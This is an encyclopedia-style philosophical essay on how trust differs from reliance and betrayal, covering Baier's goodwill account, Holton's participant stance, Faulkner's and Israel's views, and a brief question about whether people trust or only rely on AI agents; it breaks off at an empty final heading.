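# Trust, reliance and betrayal: how trust differs from reliability, in people, institutions and AI agents

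## What trust, reliance and betrayal mean

Trust is an attitude that people take towards others on whom they depend, such as friends, spouses, doctors, pilots and strangers who give them directions. Philosophers ask what trust consists of, when it is reasonable, and how it differs from counting on something to happen. As recently as 1986, the moral philosopher Annette Baier complained in *Trust and Antitrust* of a "strange silence" about trust in her own tradition. She found Aquinas on faith and hope, Locke on trust in governments, and a good deal on contracts, but no general account of whom one should trust, in what way, and why.

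An example shows the difference that interests these philosophers. You need to catch a train at seven. In one version, you set an alarm clock, but it doesn't ring, and you wake at eight and miss the train. You are annoyed, perhaps mostly at yourself for not changing the battery. In the other version, a friend who is staying the night promises to wake you at six. She is up at six and remembers her promise, but she lets you sleep because she would rather you didn't go. You wake at eight and miss the train, just as before, but now you have a grievance against her, and most people would call what she did a betrayal.

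### Reliance and trust

To rely on something happening is to plan on the supposition that it will. The philosopher Richard Holton put it roughly this way in 1994, and many writers on trust agree with him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*. You can rely on something without being certain of it. If you have doubts about an old alarm clock but go to bed without setting a second alarm, you are still relying on the clock.

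Most reliance has nothing to do with other people's characters. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives examples such as relying on the weather not to turn suddenly cold and relying on the chair you are sitting on. You can rely on a person in the same way. If the man upstairs slams his door at six every morning, you may stop setting an alarm, even if he doesn't know you exist.

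Reliability is how regularly a thing or a person performs as expected, whatever the reason. A clock that rings on 99 mornings out of 100 is as reliable as a neighbour who slams his door equally often, or a friend who keeps 99 of her 100 promises to wake people up. The friend might be fond of the people she wakes, believe that promises should be kept, or fear what people would say about her if she broke them, but her reliability is the same in each case.

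On most accounts, trust is reliance on another party plus a further element. Philosophers disagree more about what that element is, with goodwill and commitment among the candidates. A few deny that trust is a form of reliance at all. Joshua Kelsall (2024), in *Towards a Non‑Reliance Commitment Account of Trust*, argues that to trust someone is to believe that they would keep a commitment if you relied on them to keep it, and you can believe that of someone you never rely on.

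Everyday English doesn't separate "trust" from "reliance". People say they trust their brakes and rely on their friends. The philosopher Paul Faulkner distinguishes two kinds of trust, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. "Predictive trust" is relying on someone to do something and believing that they will do it. "Affective trust" also involves the thought that they ought to do it and will do it for that reason. Faulkner holds that only affective trust can be betrayed. Philosophers who contrast "trust" with "mere reliance" usually mean something like affective trust.

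Trust is an attitude of the truster, whereas trustworthiness is the property of the trusted party that makes trust in them well placed. Either can exist without the other. You can trust a friend to wake you when they will in fact let you oversleep, and you can refuse to trust a friend who would have woken you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between justified and well-grounded trust. Trust is justified when it is rational, for instance because the truster has good evidence, and it is well-grounded when the trusted party really is trustworthy. If your friend has woken you on all twenty earlier occasions but tonight, for the first time, has a private reason not to, your trust is justified but not well-grounded.

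More trust isn't always better, even between people who live up to it. Baier points out that exploitation and conspiracy thrive on trust as much as justice and fellowship do.

A trustworthy person must at least be competent and willing to do what others trust her to do, which makes trustworthiness look like a kind of reliability. Whether she must also be willing for the right reasons is unsettled. If she must, two people with identical track records could differ in trustworthiness.

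### Expectations and reactions

Much of this debate depends on a distinction between two senses of "expect". A predictive expectation is a belief about what someone or something will do. To have a normative expectation of someone is to hold them to what they ought to do. A teacher can expect every pupil to hand in an essay on Monday, in the sense that she will hold them to it, while predicting that three of them won't.

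We often trust people and also predict that they will do what we trust them to do. Kelsall says it would be odd to trust a stranger to watch your bag without also thinking that he will. With a car, we can only make a prediction. Kelsall imagines a man throwing up his hands in front of his broken-down car and declaring that it has betrayed him. The scene is comic because the man has every right to be frustrated but has no one to accuse. If a salesman lied to him about the car, he can accuse the salesman, who owed him honesty.

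When people break a normative expectation, they tend to provoke feelings such as resentment. P. F. Strawson (1962), in *Freedom and Resentment*, a lecture about free will and moral responsibility, called feelings of this kind reactive attitudes. They are responses to the goodwill, ill will or indifference that other people show us in what they do. His main examples are resentment and gratitude, and he also mentions forgiveness, love and hurt feelings. Someone who treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you may hurt you as much as someone who does it out of contempt, but you will feel a kind of resentment at the contempt that you won't feel at the accident. Similarly, gratitude is reasonable if a man meant to benefit you out of goodwill, but not if his plans happened to benefit you as a side effect.

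Strawson also distinguished two kinds of consideration that soften or remove resentment, and the distinction helps in thinking about trust. Some excuses, such as "He didn't mean to" and "He was pushed", concern the injury. They show that we shouldn't resent him for this injury, but he is still as responsible a person as ever. Others, such as "He's only a child", concern the person. They invite us to set aside some or all of the reactive attitudes because he is not, or not yet, someone to whom they properly apply. Suppose a friend promised to wake you and didn't. If an ambulance took her away during the night, she has an excuse of the first kind. If the person who promised was four years old, the excuse is of the second kind, and a clock that failed to wake you would need no excuse.

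### Disappointment, being let down, betrayal

With that vocabulary in place, the ways in which reliance can go wrong are easier to tell apart.

Philosophers of trust use "disappointment" in a narrow sense, to mean the response to a failed prediction, with no complaint against anyone. (A parent who tells a child "I'm disappointed in you" is making a complaint, so is using the word differently.) If you expect the man upstairs to slam his door at six and he has gone on holiday, you are disappointed in the narrow sense, but he hasn't wronged you.

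Someone lets you down when they were supposed to do something and didn't. This gives you grounds for complaint and normally calls for an apology, or at least an explanation. If a friend meant to wake you but set her alarm for six in the evening by mistake, you can reasonably be cross with her, but it would be a stretch to say that she betrayed you.

To betray someone is to wrong them by breaking faith with them. Exactly what betrayal requires is disputed, but the friend who stood outside your door at six and decided to leave you asleep is about as clear a case as a small everyday example can be.

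Baier writes that those who trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed", and much of the later dispute concerns the middle term, being let down. Rowland Stout (2022), in *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, holds that every betrayal is a breach of trust but many breaches of trust are not betrayals. On his view, someone who breaches your trust lets you down but may well not have betrayed you. If he is right, the friend with the badly set alarm breached your trust without betraying anyone. Someone who thinks that trust always carries the possibility of betrayal must either describe her differently or explain how a relationship can be open to betrayal when this particular failure was not one.

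Trust, reliance and betrayal are not defined by how much the truster loses. In Kelsall's example, Sally trusts Joanne with a dark secret. Joanne tells it to Arabella, who sets off to spread it around town but dies in a car accident on the way. The secret never gets out, so Sally loses nothing, but Joanne has still betrayed her by disregarding the fact that Sally was depending on her. When the alarm clock fails, by contrast, you miss your train but nobody has wronged you.

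### What trusting someone involves

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three conditions for trusting. The truster must be open to harm from the trusted party, particularly betrayal, and must rely on them to be both competent and willing to do what they are trusted to do.

At a minimum, a truster is vulnerable to the chance that the other party won't do what they are trusted to do. The truster can reduce that chance by checking up on them, but past some point the checking weakens the trust. If you ask someone to drive your car straight home after work and then secretly follow them the whole way, you may get what you wanted, but it is hard to call this trusting. Trusting someone normally means leaving them some discretion over how to do what you entrusted to them. A friend you trust to wake you can knock, shake you by the shoulder or turn on the radio, and you leave it to her to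 notice if knocking doesn't work.

Competence is relative to the task. You would not ask a friend who sleeps until noon to wake you at six, however devoted she was, but you might still trust her with your house keys. The competence needed can also be moral. A person you trust to be honest with you has to know what honesty involves, and some well-meaning people don't know this.

The trusted party's willingness also matters. Your friend may be an early riser and able to knock on a door, but that doesn't help if she doesn't intend to do it. Nobody in the debate denies this, but two broad camps disagree about whether it matters where the willingness comes from.

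One camp treats trust as an estimate of risk. On this view, you trust your friend to wake you if you judge that the risk of relying on her is low and rely on her accordingly. She is trustworthy if she is willing to wake you, whatever her motive, so the main question is how likely it is that she will still have that motive in the morning. Karen Jones, who belongs to the other camp, named these "risk-assessment views". They don't try to distinguish trust from mere reliance.

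Most of the philosophers in the debate are in the other camp, which holds that trust takes more than a low estimate of risk. Suppose you are quite sure that your friend will wake you because you know she wants the spare room to herself by half past six. On this view, you are relying on her but not yet trusting her. Trust might also require a particular motive, such as concern for you, or something that doesn't depend on her motives, such as a commitment she has made.

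Both camps were thinking first of people, and then of groups of people. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools such as files, email or code. People give it tasks and some freedom in how to do them, much as they do with a person they trust, so it is natural to ask whether they trust the agent or only rely on it. Jones wrote in 1996, in a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, that we can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial". Her examples suggest that by artificial agents she meant firms and government bodies.

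## Who trusts whom, and with what

In the story of the missed train, you trusted a friend to wake you at six. That trust involves you, the friend, and the waking. Philosophers treat trust as a relation because "trusts", like "gives", links people to one another and to some further thing. If any one of the three changes, a true claim about trust can become false.

Trust needn't be mutual. You may trust a surgeon with your life while she trusts you with nothing. It also needn't pass from one person to the next. You can trust your friend, and she can trust her brother, and you might still refuse to lend him your car. In some groups trust is mutual and does extend to friends of friends, and according to *The Topology of Communities of Trust* such groups can become isolated from everyone around them.

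### What fills the third place

Baier writes the relation as "A trusts B with valued thing C". She follows John Locke in modelling trust on entrusting, which means handing something over for another person to look after, because nobody can create or look after everything they care about alone. We need other people's help with our health, reputation and children, and anyone well placed to look after such things is also well placed to damage them. So in any case of trust, we can ask which valued thing the trusted party could take away or damage. Baier concedes that a definite C is sometimes hard to find.

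Most later writers prefer the form "A trusts B to do X". Richard Holton used it in 1994 and the political theorist Russell Hardin in 2002. *Navigating Vagueness* (Israel, 2025) reports Jason D'Cruz's remark that philosophers mostly assume this form rather than argue for it, probably because of Baier's influence. D'Cruz argues in *Trust within Limits* (2018) that the basic notion is "A trusts B in domain D", where a domain is an area such as money or child care.

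These forms can lead to different judgments about whether someone lived up to your trust. Suppose you ask a babysitter to put your daughter to bed by eight, and he does, but then he goes to the pub. He did what you asked (X), but he left your daughter (C) unprotected and failed badly in the domain of child care. Someone who prefers the "to do X" form has to add that you also trusted him to stay in the house, although you never mentioned it.

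On any of these forms, whether a person counts as trustworthy depends on who is trusting her and with what, even if her skills, habits and scruples stay the same. Suppose Helen keeps the books for a small building firm. She is accurate and has never stolen, but she gossips. Her employer is right to trust her to pay the suppliers. If he also tells her in confidence that he is getting divorced, she will soon tell much of the office. But Helen's sister has been confiding worse things to her for thirty years, and Helen has repeated none of them, because she doesn't gossip about family. The circumstances matter as well. Helen's employer can safely leave the accounts to her in an ordinary month, but perhaps not when Helen's husband is bidding for a contract with the firm.

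### Discretion and its limits

Baier thinks that being trustworthy includes knowing the limits of your discretion. Her example is a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. He may mean well, but he has acted in an untrustworthy way as a babysitter, because the parents left him in charge only of the child. The example matters for Baier's own theory, which holds that trusting people means relying on their goodwill. If someone with the best of intentions can be untrustworthy by doing too much, then trustworthiness requires more than goodwill.

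She makes the same point about a friend you confide your troubles to. You trust her to listen and to keep what you say to herself, but usually not to deal with the source of the trouble without asking you. Within that limit, the friend still has to decide, for example, how to respond and, unless you have sworn her to absolute secrecy, when it would be right to tell someone else.

Even a small errand leaves some room for judgement. A reader for the journal that published Baier's paper objected that a child sent to post a letter has no discretion. Baier answered that life is full of surprises. In Washington, for example, the authorities sealed the mailboxes on Inauguration Day as a precaution. If the child finds the box sealed, you trust them to bring the letter home rather than leave it on a ledge or go too far looking for another box.

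Discretion also makes trust dangerous. Baier recalls postmen in Greek villages who read her mail and told her the news as they handed it over. Their curiosity could have led to blackmail, but it also meant they knew when and where she had moved, and they brought her letters to the new address without instructions. Surgeons and plumbers need still more freedom to decide what to do, and one who botches the work, or does it against the client's interests, can pass it off as an honest judgement that turned out badly. Baier therefore sees the special risk of trusting as harm that the truster hasn't noticed yet. The truster needs judgement too, since the more discretion she gives, the less clear it is whether the other party has failed her. Baier thinks such relationships survive only with some tact and willingness to forgive on both sides.

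In all these cases it is fairly easy to say what the truster handed over. It is harder to say what you trust people to do in Baier's example of the library stacks. You have to go into a deserted part of a library, so you glance at the few people there, judge that they aren't dangerous, and carry on.

Baier concludes that you trust the strangers around you with your peace and safety here and now, and not with your safety in the long run. This involves more than trusting them to leave you alone, since you would thank a stranger who shoved you roughly out of the way of a toppling shelf. But it doesn't cover everything a well-meaning stranger might do for your safety. If someone grabbed you from behind and frightened you badly to teach you to be more careful, she may be sincere, and you may even be safer in future, but you would want to know what business it was of hers. Baier describes trust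 as letting someone look after a thing you value, and she admits that she has to give "look after" a very weak sense to make the case of strangers fit.

That description fits, but people don't enter a library with so exact a thought in mind. Baier identifies C, what is entrusted, by imagining what strangers might do and asking which of those acts we would resent. This is a reasonable way to find the limits of trust, but it suggests that the truster often doesn't know those limits beforehand.

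### Israel's proposal: trusting people to follow the rules of a relationship

Israel's paper is about this kind of vagueness. In his main example, you go away and trust your friend Mel to look after your three-year-old son, who needs an exact daily dose of a medicine. After you leave there is a shortage, and Mel has only half of what your son will need. She can't reach you or the doctor. If she decides that the shortage excuses her from giving him any medicine, you will reasonably think that she has broken your trust. But if you trust someone to buy concert tickets and the concert is sold out, he hasn't broken your trust by coming home without them. Both tasks have become impossible as you described them, and "A trusts B to do X" doesn't explain why Mel is still expected to do something about the medicine when the ticket buyer can simply come home.

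Israel considers two repairs. The first is that in trusting Mel to give the medicine, you also implicitly trusted her to do many other things, such as calling an ambulance if your son reacted badly and acting sensibly if the medicine ran short. Israel objects that nobody thinks of trust as a long list of contingent promises. The list would also have to include mutually exclusive actions, because Mel has discretion and could honour your trust in any one of several ways. The second is to describe X more generally, as looking after your son's health. But suppose Mel has been reading about alternative medicine and gives him homeopathic drops instead, and they somehow work. She has looked after his health but has still violated your trust.

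Israel thinks domains of trust do better because a domain can cover situations that neither party foresaw. But he objects that Mel can't tell from the idea of a domain whether a particular action falls inside it, and that the truster's expectations alone set its boundaries, so the trusted party has no say. A defender of domains could answer the second objection by letting both parties set the boundaries. The first is harder to answer, and it also applies to Israel's own view.

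Israel argues that to trust someone is to rely on them to follow the rules that make up your relationship with them. He compares these to the rules of chess. People who move the pieces without following the rules aren't playing chess, and similarly, two people are friends, or parent and babysitter, partly because certain norms apply between them. He includes thin relationships, such as those between colleagues or fellow citizens, as well as close ones. These rules are general, so they limit what Mel may do without dictating each step. They might require her to give the full dose until the medicine runs out, watch the boy closely afterwards, and try to find more. Because she is your friend, she might have to go further out of her way to find it than a hired carer would. If there were complications, a professional might treat the boy herself, whereas Mel should take him to hospital.

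Neither party can decide these rules just by having an opinion about them. Israel borrows an example about a birthday party from Katherine Hawley, who explains trust in terms of commitment. If you and I are good friends, you can trust me to come to your party, and you can feel let down if I don't. But I may think of us as acquaintances and see no obligation to go. On Israel's account, our disagreement about whether I broke your trust is really about what our relationship is, and there may be good reasons on both sides. He recommends talking about it, but doesn't expect that to settle everything, since any explicit instruction also needs interpreting. For the rest he relies on practice, because people learn what friendship or child care requires by taking part in it and being corrected.

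So Israel moves the vagueness without removing it, as he more or less accepts. Mel still has to choose between full doses for a few days and half doses for the whole trip, and "follow the rules of our friendship" doesn't settle which. But his account does explain why she can get it wrong in good faith, and why your instructions weren't final.

Israel's account fits strangers less well. He says that we can only rely on the police in a foreign country, not trust them, because we don't know whether they take their duties seriously. That looks like a reason why trusting them would be unwise, but it doesn't show that a naive tourist couldn't trust them. Baier counts asking a stranger for directions in a foreign city as an ordinary case of trust, and most people who ask know no more about the stranger than about the police.

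### Is trust in a person more basic?

All the accounts so far start from trust as a three-place relation, and differ over what fills the third place. Faulkner (2015), in *The Attitude of Trust is Basic*, argues that this is the wrong starting point, because the two-place "A trusts B" is more basic than "A trusts B to do X". He thinks the one-place "A is trusting", which describes an attitude towards people in general, may be more basic still. He calls the three-place form contractual, and thinks we explain it by the other two. For example, you trust your friend to wake you because you trust your friend.

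Part of his evidence is how people talk. A girl who is asked why she left her diary on the desk says that she trusts her parents. She might mean only that she trusts them not to read it, but more naturally she is describing her attitude to them. That attitude can't be the same as trusting them to do everything, since there is always a limit to what we trust people to do. Faulkner thinks that it can't be the same as trusting them to do a shorter list of things either, because there is no particular thing for which she has to rely on them. He also points out that if A trusts B, there must be some X that A trusts B to do, but A can trust B to do some X without trusting B more generally, as Helen's employer does.

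The one-way implication doesn't show, as Faulkner needs it to, that trusting a person is more basic than trusting them to do something. If an orchestra is in tune, some instrument in it is in tune, but an instrument can be in tune when the orchestra is not. That doesn't make the tuning of orchestras more basic than the tuning of instruments. Defenders of three-place trust can similarly say that trusting a person consists of trusting them to do many things, and that which things is roughly clear from context. For example, a mother who says she trusts her teenage son doesn't mean that she would trust him to perform surgery on her.

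Faulkner has another reason for treating the three-place form as secondary. He thinks it mixes an action with an attitude, because to trust B to do X is to rely on B to do X and to do so trustingly, whereas "A trusts B" describes only an attitude. His opponents deny that trusting B to do X has to involve any action. A neighbour with no children may trust the babysitter to keep children safe and never need to hire him. Philosophers such as Kelsall, who think that trust doesn't require reliance, can accept this example. So can those who define trust as reliance plus something else, if they say, as Israel does, that reliance is itself an attitude. On either view, trusting B to do X can be an attitude without an action, which removes Faulkner's contrast between the two forms.

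Faulkner also argues from distrust. You don't trust your car mechanic to deliver your post, but you don't distrust him either, because delivering post isn't his job. Nobody says "I distrust him to do X", so Faulkner thinks that distrust must be an attitude to a person, and that trust, its opposite, must be one too. He adds that people who lose trust in someone seldom become neutral about them. If you stop taking it for granted that the mechanic's quote is honest, you are already suspicious. But a three-place account can explain both facts. On this view, to distrust someone is to believe that they have a commitment and to doubt that they will keep it. The mechanic has no commitment to deliver your post, so there is nothing to doubt. He does have a commitment to quote honestly, so once you doubt that he will keep it, you distrust him.

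In the argument from trustworthiness, a man trusts a friend to lend him her car for a plan that will end badly. She sees what will happen and refuses to give him the keys. If being trustworthy meant doing what others trust you to do, her refusal would have been untrustworthy, but it was the trustworthy thing to do. Faulkner draws here on the Danish theologian Knud Ejler Løgstrup, who held that what we owe to those who trust us comes from their dependence on us and may differ from what they ask for. Someone who simply trusts his friend expects her to do the right thing, whatever that turns out to be, and she did so by refusing.

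Defenders of the three-place form can reply that trustworthiness depends on the commitments a person really has, and that the friend never committed herself to helping with a harmful plan. This seems right, but it means conceding that the truster's expectations don't settle what X is. Israel reached a similar conclusion from the opposite starting point when he argued that neither party's opinion fixes the rules.

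Infant trust is harder for the three-place account to explain. Baier held that other trust grows out of infant trust, and that an account of trust shouldn't demand concepts or abilities that a child can't have. Faulkner argues that to trust someone to do something, you have to imagine the situation from their side and see that they have a commitment, or that your depending on them gives them a reason to act. A baby can't do that, but he can have confidence in his mother. Defenders of the three-place account can reply that the baby merely expects her to feed him, as a dog expects its owner to. This reply is consistent, but it reduces infant trust to prediction, so they would have to explain how later trust could grow out of it.

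Like Faulkner, Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton want to drop the third place. They argued in 2017 that trust is fundamentally two-place, like love and friendship, although Holton's earlier paper used the three-place form. They point out that "I rely on you" sounds unfinished until you say for what, whereas "I trust you" doesn't. As Israel describes their view, the relationship between two people shapes a cluster of attitudes and expectations, and leaving open exactly what one person trusts the other to do makes room for discretion. Israel agrees that relationships are important but thinks the conclusion doesn't follow. If trust is a form of reliance, the truster has to rely on something, and he fills the third place with the rules of the relationship.

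Karen Jones objected earlier, in *Trust and Terror* (2004), that three-place analyses leave out a basic kind of trust, which terror often undermines. She called it "basal trust", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust*. After a train bombing, for example, a woman might be unable to board a train the next week, even though she hasn't stopped trusting any particular passenger to do any particular thing. A three-place description would be that she has stopped trusting strangers with her safety, which is close to what Baier says about the library. That description names nobody in particular and covers most of what could go wrong, so it is hard to distinguish from Faulkner's claim that she is no longer trusting.

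### Whether "Is she trustworthy?" is a complete question

The dispute affects what a question like "Is Helen trustworthy?" means. If trust always involves one party trusting another with something, the question has no answer until we know who would be trusting her and with what, although in conversation this is often obvious. People can still give a general verdict, as they do in job references, but it sums up many particular verdicts, and the reader needs to know which tasks those covered.

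If Faulkner is right, we can ask whether Helen is trustworthy without having a task in mind, because a trustworthy person does the appropriate thing by those who depend on her. We might well decide that Helen isn't trustworthy, and that her employer trusts her to pay the suppliers but doesn't trust her. On Israel's view, we need to specify a relationship more than a task, and Helen is trustworthy as a sister but less so as an employee.

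These answers differ most when we have evidence about one task and must decide about another. Suppose Helen's employer learns that she has kept her sister's secrets well. If trustworthiness belongs to the person, he has some evidence that he can tell her his own. If it belongs to a person, a truster and a task together, he has learned very little until he finds out why she kept them. If she did it out of loyalty to her sister, he shouldn't assume that she would do the same for him.

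## The argument that trust can be betrayed and reliance only disappointed

To predict what Helen will do with his secrets, her employer only needs to know how often she keeps them. The usual argument that trusting her involves more than prediction starts from how people respond when others fail them.

Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits, according to the story, that his neighbours used him as a clock. Baier points out that if he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed with him, but he wouldn't have let them down, let alone betrayed them. Compare the friend who promised to wake you at six and then stood outside your door and decided not to. Other people were relying on Kant and on the friend, but only the friend betrayed anyone. Set out in steps, the argument is this:

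1. When some of the people and things we rely on fail us, the failure warrants only disappointment.
2. When others fail us, the failure warrants a sense of betrayal.
3. The difference doesn't come from how likely the failure was or how much we lost by it.
4. So trust, the attitude that leaves us open to betrayal, contains something that mere reliance lacks.

### Testing the premises

Premise 1 is about which reactions a failure warrants, so it can be true even though people sometimes feel betrayed by a printer. They usually admit later that the feeling was silly.

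Kant is a better example than a printer because he is a person. His neighbours could have resented him for other things, such as breaking their windows, so the difference between disappointment and betrayal can't simply be the difference between things and people. It doesn't seem to depend on what Kant knew either. If a neighbour had told him that the whole street set its clocks by him, it would have been kind of him to warn them before sleeping late, but he wouldn't have owed anyone an apology for sleeping late unless he had agreed to keep time for them.

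One clear case is enough to support premise 2, and the friend at the door is one. When a friend betrays you, you can demand an explanation from her, and you can forgive her or refuse to. None of this makes sense with an alarm clock, however upset you are about the train. So betrayal isn't just disappointment felt more strongly, though a sceptic might say it is.

Not every failure of trust warrants a sense of betrayal, though. Baier's phrase "or at least let down" covers cases like the friend who set her alarm wrongly. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* criticizes most of the later literature for ignoring this qualification. Some writers omit it deliberately. In *Matters of Trust as Matters of Attachment Security*, Kirton uses "betrayal" as shorthand for a family of personal harms that includes being let down. The shorthand is harmless if the reader remembers it, but a theory that explains only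 betrayal in the strict sense will leave out many ordinary failures of trust.

We can support premise 3 by varying the probability and the stakes separately, starting with probability. Kant was presumably more regular in his habits than most people are in keeping promises. If a sense of betrayal were just the shock of a confident prediction going wrong, his neighbours should have felt it more than you did when your friend let you sleep. In her 1991 Tanner Lectures, Baier describes a man who has given his bank a standing order to send someone the same flowers every birthday. The flowers will come unless the bank collapses. But if the recipient said that she could trust him to remember her birthday, she would be speaking ironically, if not sourly.

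Kirton gives a pair of examples in which the stakes are the same. John has to submit an essay to a journal tonight and has no time to buy dinner. He knows that his flatmate Elis is going food shopping, and that he can take something from the shared fridge without Elis noticing. Maria is in the same position, except that her flatmate Izzy has offered to buy food for her and be paid back later. If Elis and Izzy both stay at home, John and Maria both go hungry, but John is only frustrated, whereas Izzy has betrayed Maria, or at least let her down. John couldn't complain that Elis hadn't gone shopping even if Elis were happy to share his food, so the difference isn't just that John was planning to steal.

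So premise 3 looks right, but it rules out only two explanations of the difference. An obvious third is that Izzy broke a promise, since she told Maria that she would buy the food. People who think that trust is just a low estimate of risk can accept all three premises and say that Maria's complaint is about the broken promise, whatever her attitude to Izzy was. Suppose Maria expected Izzy to keep her promise only because Izzy dreads arguments. If Izzy doesn't go shopping, Maria can still complain that Izzy broke her promise.

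The argument has a gap, because its premises are about a difference between two situations and its conclusion is about a difference between two attitudes. To close it, we need a case in which people keep relying on the same others for the same thing while their attitude changes.

### The poisoned shop

Baier writes that "we can still rely where we no longer trust." In her example, someone has deliberately poisoned some of the food in the local shop. The customers may have nowhere else to buy food, so they keep going there, and the shop appoints security guards. The customers used to rely, without giving it a thought, on other people not to poison the food, and now they rely on those people's fear of the guards.

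The customers seem able to lose trust without losing confidence. Suppose the guards are so good that the food is now safer than it ever was, and the customers know it. They may be more confident than before that nobody will poison them, and still say that they don't trust their fellow shoppers as they used to. If that description makes sense, their trust involved more than a favourable estimate of the odds, and we can conclude this without asking who would be entitled to feel betrayed.

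Baier thinks the customers have lost their reliance on other people's goodwill towards them. We can rely on people's habits, their fear or anger, or motives that have nothing to do with us, without trusting them. A comedian depends on the audience's reactions and a blackmailer on the victim's, but neither has to trust anyone. Trust is often mixed with these other kinds of reliance. We may rely on a shopkeeper's concern for his profits to make him take precautions against poisoners, and also trust him to want his customers unharmed, at least when that costs him nothing.

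From this she arrives at what she calls a first approximation, that trust is "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or to a lack of goodwill. You accept the vulnerability by leaving the other person an opportunity to harm you. If ill will were impossible, there would be no risk, and if you expected it, you would be foolish or desperate rather than trusting. Baier allows for unconscious trust, and for trust that the trusted party doesn't know about.

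The definition gives a simple explanation of betrayal. When your friend lets you miss your train, you find out that she cared less about what you wanted than you had supposed. Kant's neighbours learn nothing about his attitude to them when he sleeps in, because they weren't relying on that attitude.

Baier's original definition works less well for people who mean well but are incompetent. In the Tanner Lectures she changed it to accepted vulnerability to another's "power to harm one", which covers the harm such people do, and she treated trust as involving a belief in the other person's competence as well as their goodwill. The new definition depends heavily on that belief, because the customers in the guarded shop also accept that other people have the power to harm them. They still differ from people who trust in that they aren't relying on goodwill.

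### Holton's objections to goodwill

Holton agreed with Baier that trust is more than reliance, but he argued in 1994 that reliance on goodwill is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust.

His example of relying on goodwill without trust is the confidence trickster. A man asks you for his train fare, claiming that someone has stolen his wallet. His plan depends on your kindness, so he relies on your goodwill and is vulnerable if you have none, but he doesn't trust you. In Kirton's version with the flatmates, Maria has no deadline and lies to Izzy to get a free dinner. It would be possible but strange to say that Maria trusts Izzy to be gullible.

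Baier's definition seems to count the trickster as trusting you, so her defenders have had to add to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Zac Cogley proposed in 2012 that a truster believes the other person will show goodwill and also owes it. The trickster doesn't believe you owe him anything. This seems a good repair, but trust now differs from reliance largely because the truster believes they are owed something.

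Holton argued that people can trust without relying on goodwill towards themselves, and gave the example of estranged parents. Each may trust the other to look after their children, even if neither has any goodwill left for the other. A defender of Baier can answer this fairly easily. If trusting is like entrusting, as she says, the goodwill that matters may be towards whatever you have entrusted, and both parents have goodwill towards the children.

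Baier's own example of the enemy who respects a white flag is harder to reconcile with the view that trust relies on goodwill. Soldiers who surrender under a white flag trust the other side not to shoot, though the other side was trying to kill them a minute ago and may still hate them and their cause. Baier says the goodwill may be minimal, so perhaps it is enough that the enemy doesn't want to shoot people who have surrendered. But he may badly want to shoot them and hold his fire because he thinks soldiers should obey the laws of war. If that motive also counts as goodwill, it is hard to say which respectable motives don't.

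Karen Jones once defended a goodwill theory herself, but she came to think that this problem was serious and gave up the theory. If goodwill means friendly feeling, the theory excludes too many cases of trust. If goodwill also includes conscientiousness and the like, it becomes "a meaningless catchall" for any positive motive, as she wrote in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes.

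None of this undermines the four-step argument, whose conclusion is only that trust involves something more than reliance. But it does suggest that this extra element isn't a particular motive the truster counts on.

### The participant stance

Holton looked for the difference between trust and reliance in the truster's own attitude. He first distinguished relying on something happening from relying on a person to do it. A burglar who plans to break in next week may rely on the family going on holiday. He works their absence into his plans as he might a moonless night, but it would be odd to say that he is relying on them to go. Kant's neighbours relied on his walk happening in much the same way.

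Relying on a person to do something is closer to trust, but Holton thought it still isn't enough, because you can do it while regarding the person as a kind of instrument. The trickster relies on you in this way to hand over the money, and if you don't, he has picked the wrong person and will try someone else. On Holton's view, to trust someone is to rely on them to do something while taking the participant stance towards them, which means treating them as a responsible person, as Strawson described. For trust, he thought, this stance involves a readiness to feel betrayed if they fail you and grateful if they don't.

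His main example is an exercise from a drama class. The rest of the class stands around you in a circle and spins you until you lose your bearings. Then you shut your eyes and let yourself fall, and they are supposed to catch you. If you trust them, you rely on them to catch you, and you will feel betrayed if they step back and let you hit the floor. If they catch you, you may be a little grateful, even though catching you was the point of the exercise.

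We can also imagine the same fall without trust. Suppose you think your classmates would enjoy seeing you hit the floor, but the teacher has said she will fail anyone who doesn't help catch you. You know they are desperate to pass, so you shut your eyes and fall. You are relying on the same people to do the same thing, at the same risk. If they drop you, you will probably be angry, since it is wrong to drop people on the floor, but you won't feel that they have betrayed you. You may mostly feel that you misjudged how much they cared about their marks.

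Holton thought you can decide to trust your classmates without already believing they will catch you, though Pamela Hieronymi has argued that full trust involves that belief. Either way, the difference between the two falls does not depend on how likely your classmates are to catch you. The example also avoids the problem with the promise, because your classmates have taken on the same task both times and only your attitude to them has changed.

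Holton's other well-known example involves no failure. Two people are climbing together, and one needs help over a difficult stretch. She can take her companion's hand or the rope, and she thinks both are equally safe. Holton says she may still have a reason to take the hand. If she does, she trusts her companion, and their relationship moves forward a little. If she takes the rope, her companion needn't be insulted, but that moment of trust won't happen.

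Taking the hand can bring the climber some friendship, but only if she already regards the hand differently from the rope. If she took it only as something to hold on to, with no more thought for its owner than for the person who made the rope, she would get up the rock face but her relationship with the owner would be much as it was. Someone who thinks of trust as a gamble may be right that the hand offers the same chance of getting up as the rope, with some friendship as an extra benefit, but this doesn't explain how she could gain the friendship.

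The participant stance also deals well with the cases that troubled Baier. Estranged parents and enemy soldiers can hold one another responsible without any goodwill between them. But we take this stance towards people most of the time, including when we aren't trusting them with anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Katherine Hawley's example of a woman whose partner has come to rely on her to make his dinner every night. He regards her as a responsible person and is no doubt grateful. But he knows that she doesn't want her cooking to become a matter of trust, and he needn't feel betrayed if she doesn't make dinner one evening.

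Holton could reply that the partner isn't ready to feel betrayed, and so doesn't trust her to cook. This answers the example, but it means that the readiness, and not the participant stance, explains why trust is missing. We wanted to know what in trust leaves us open to betrayal, and the answer is now a readiness to feel betrayed. That answer directs us to the truster's attitude instead of the other person's motives, but it doesn't explain very much. Holton himself later put less weight on betrayal in a 2017 paper with Jacopo Domenicucci, as *Demoralising Trust* points out.

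### Being betrayed and feeling betrayed

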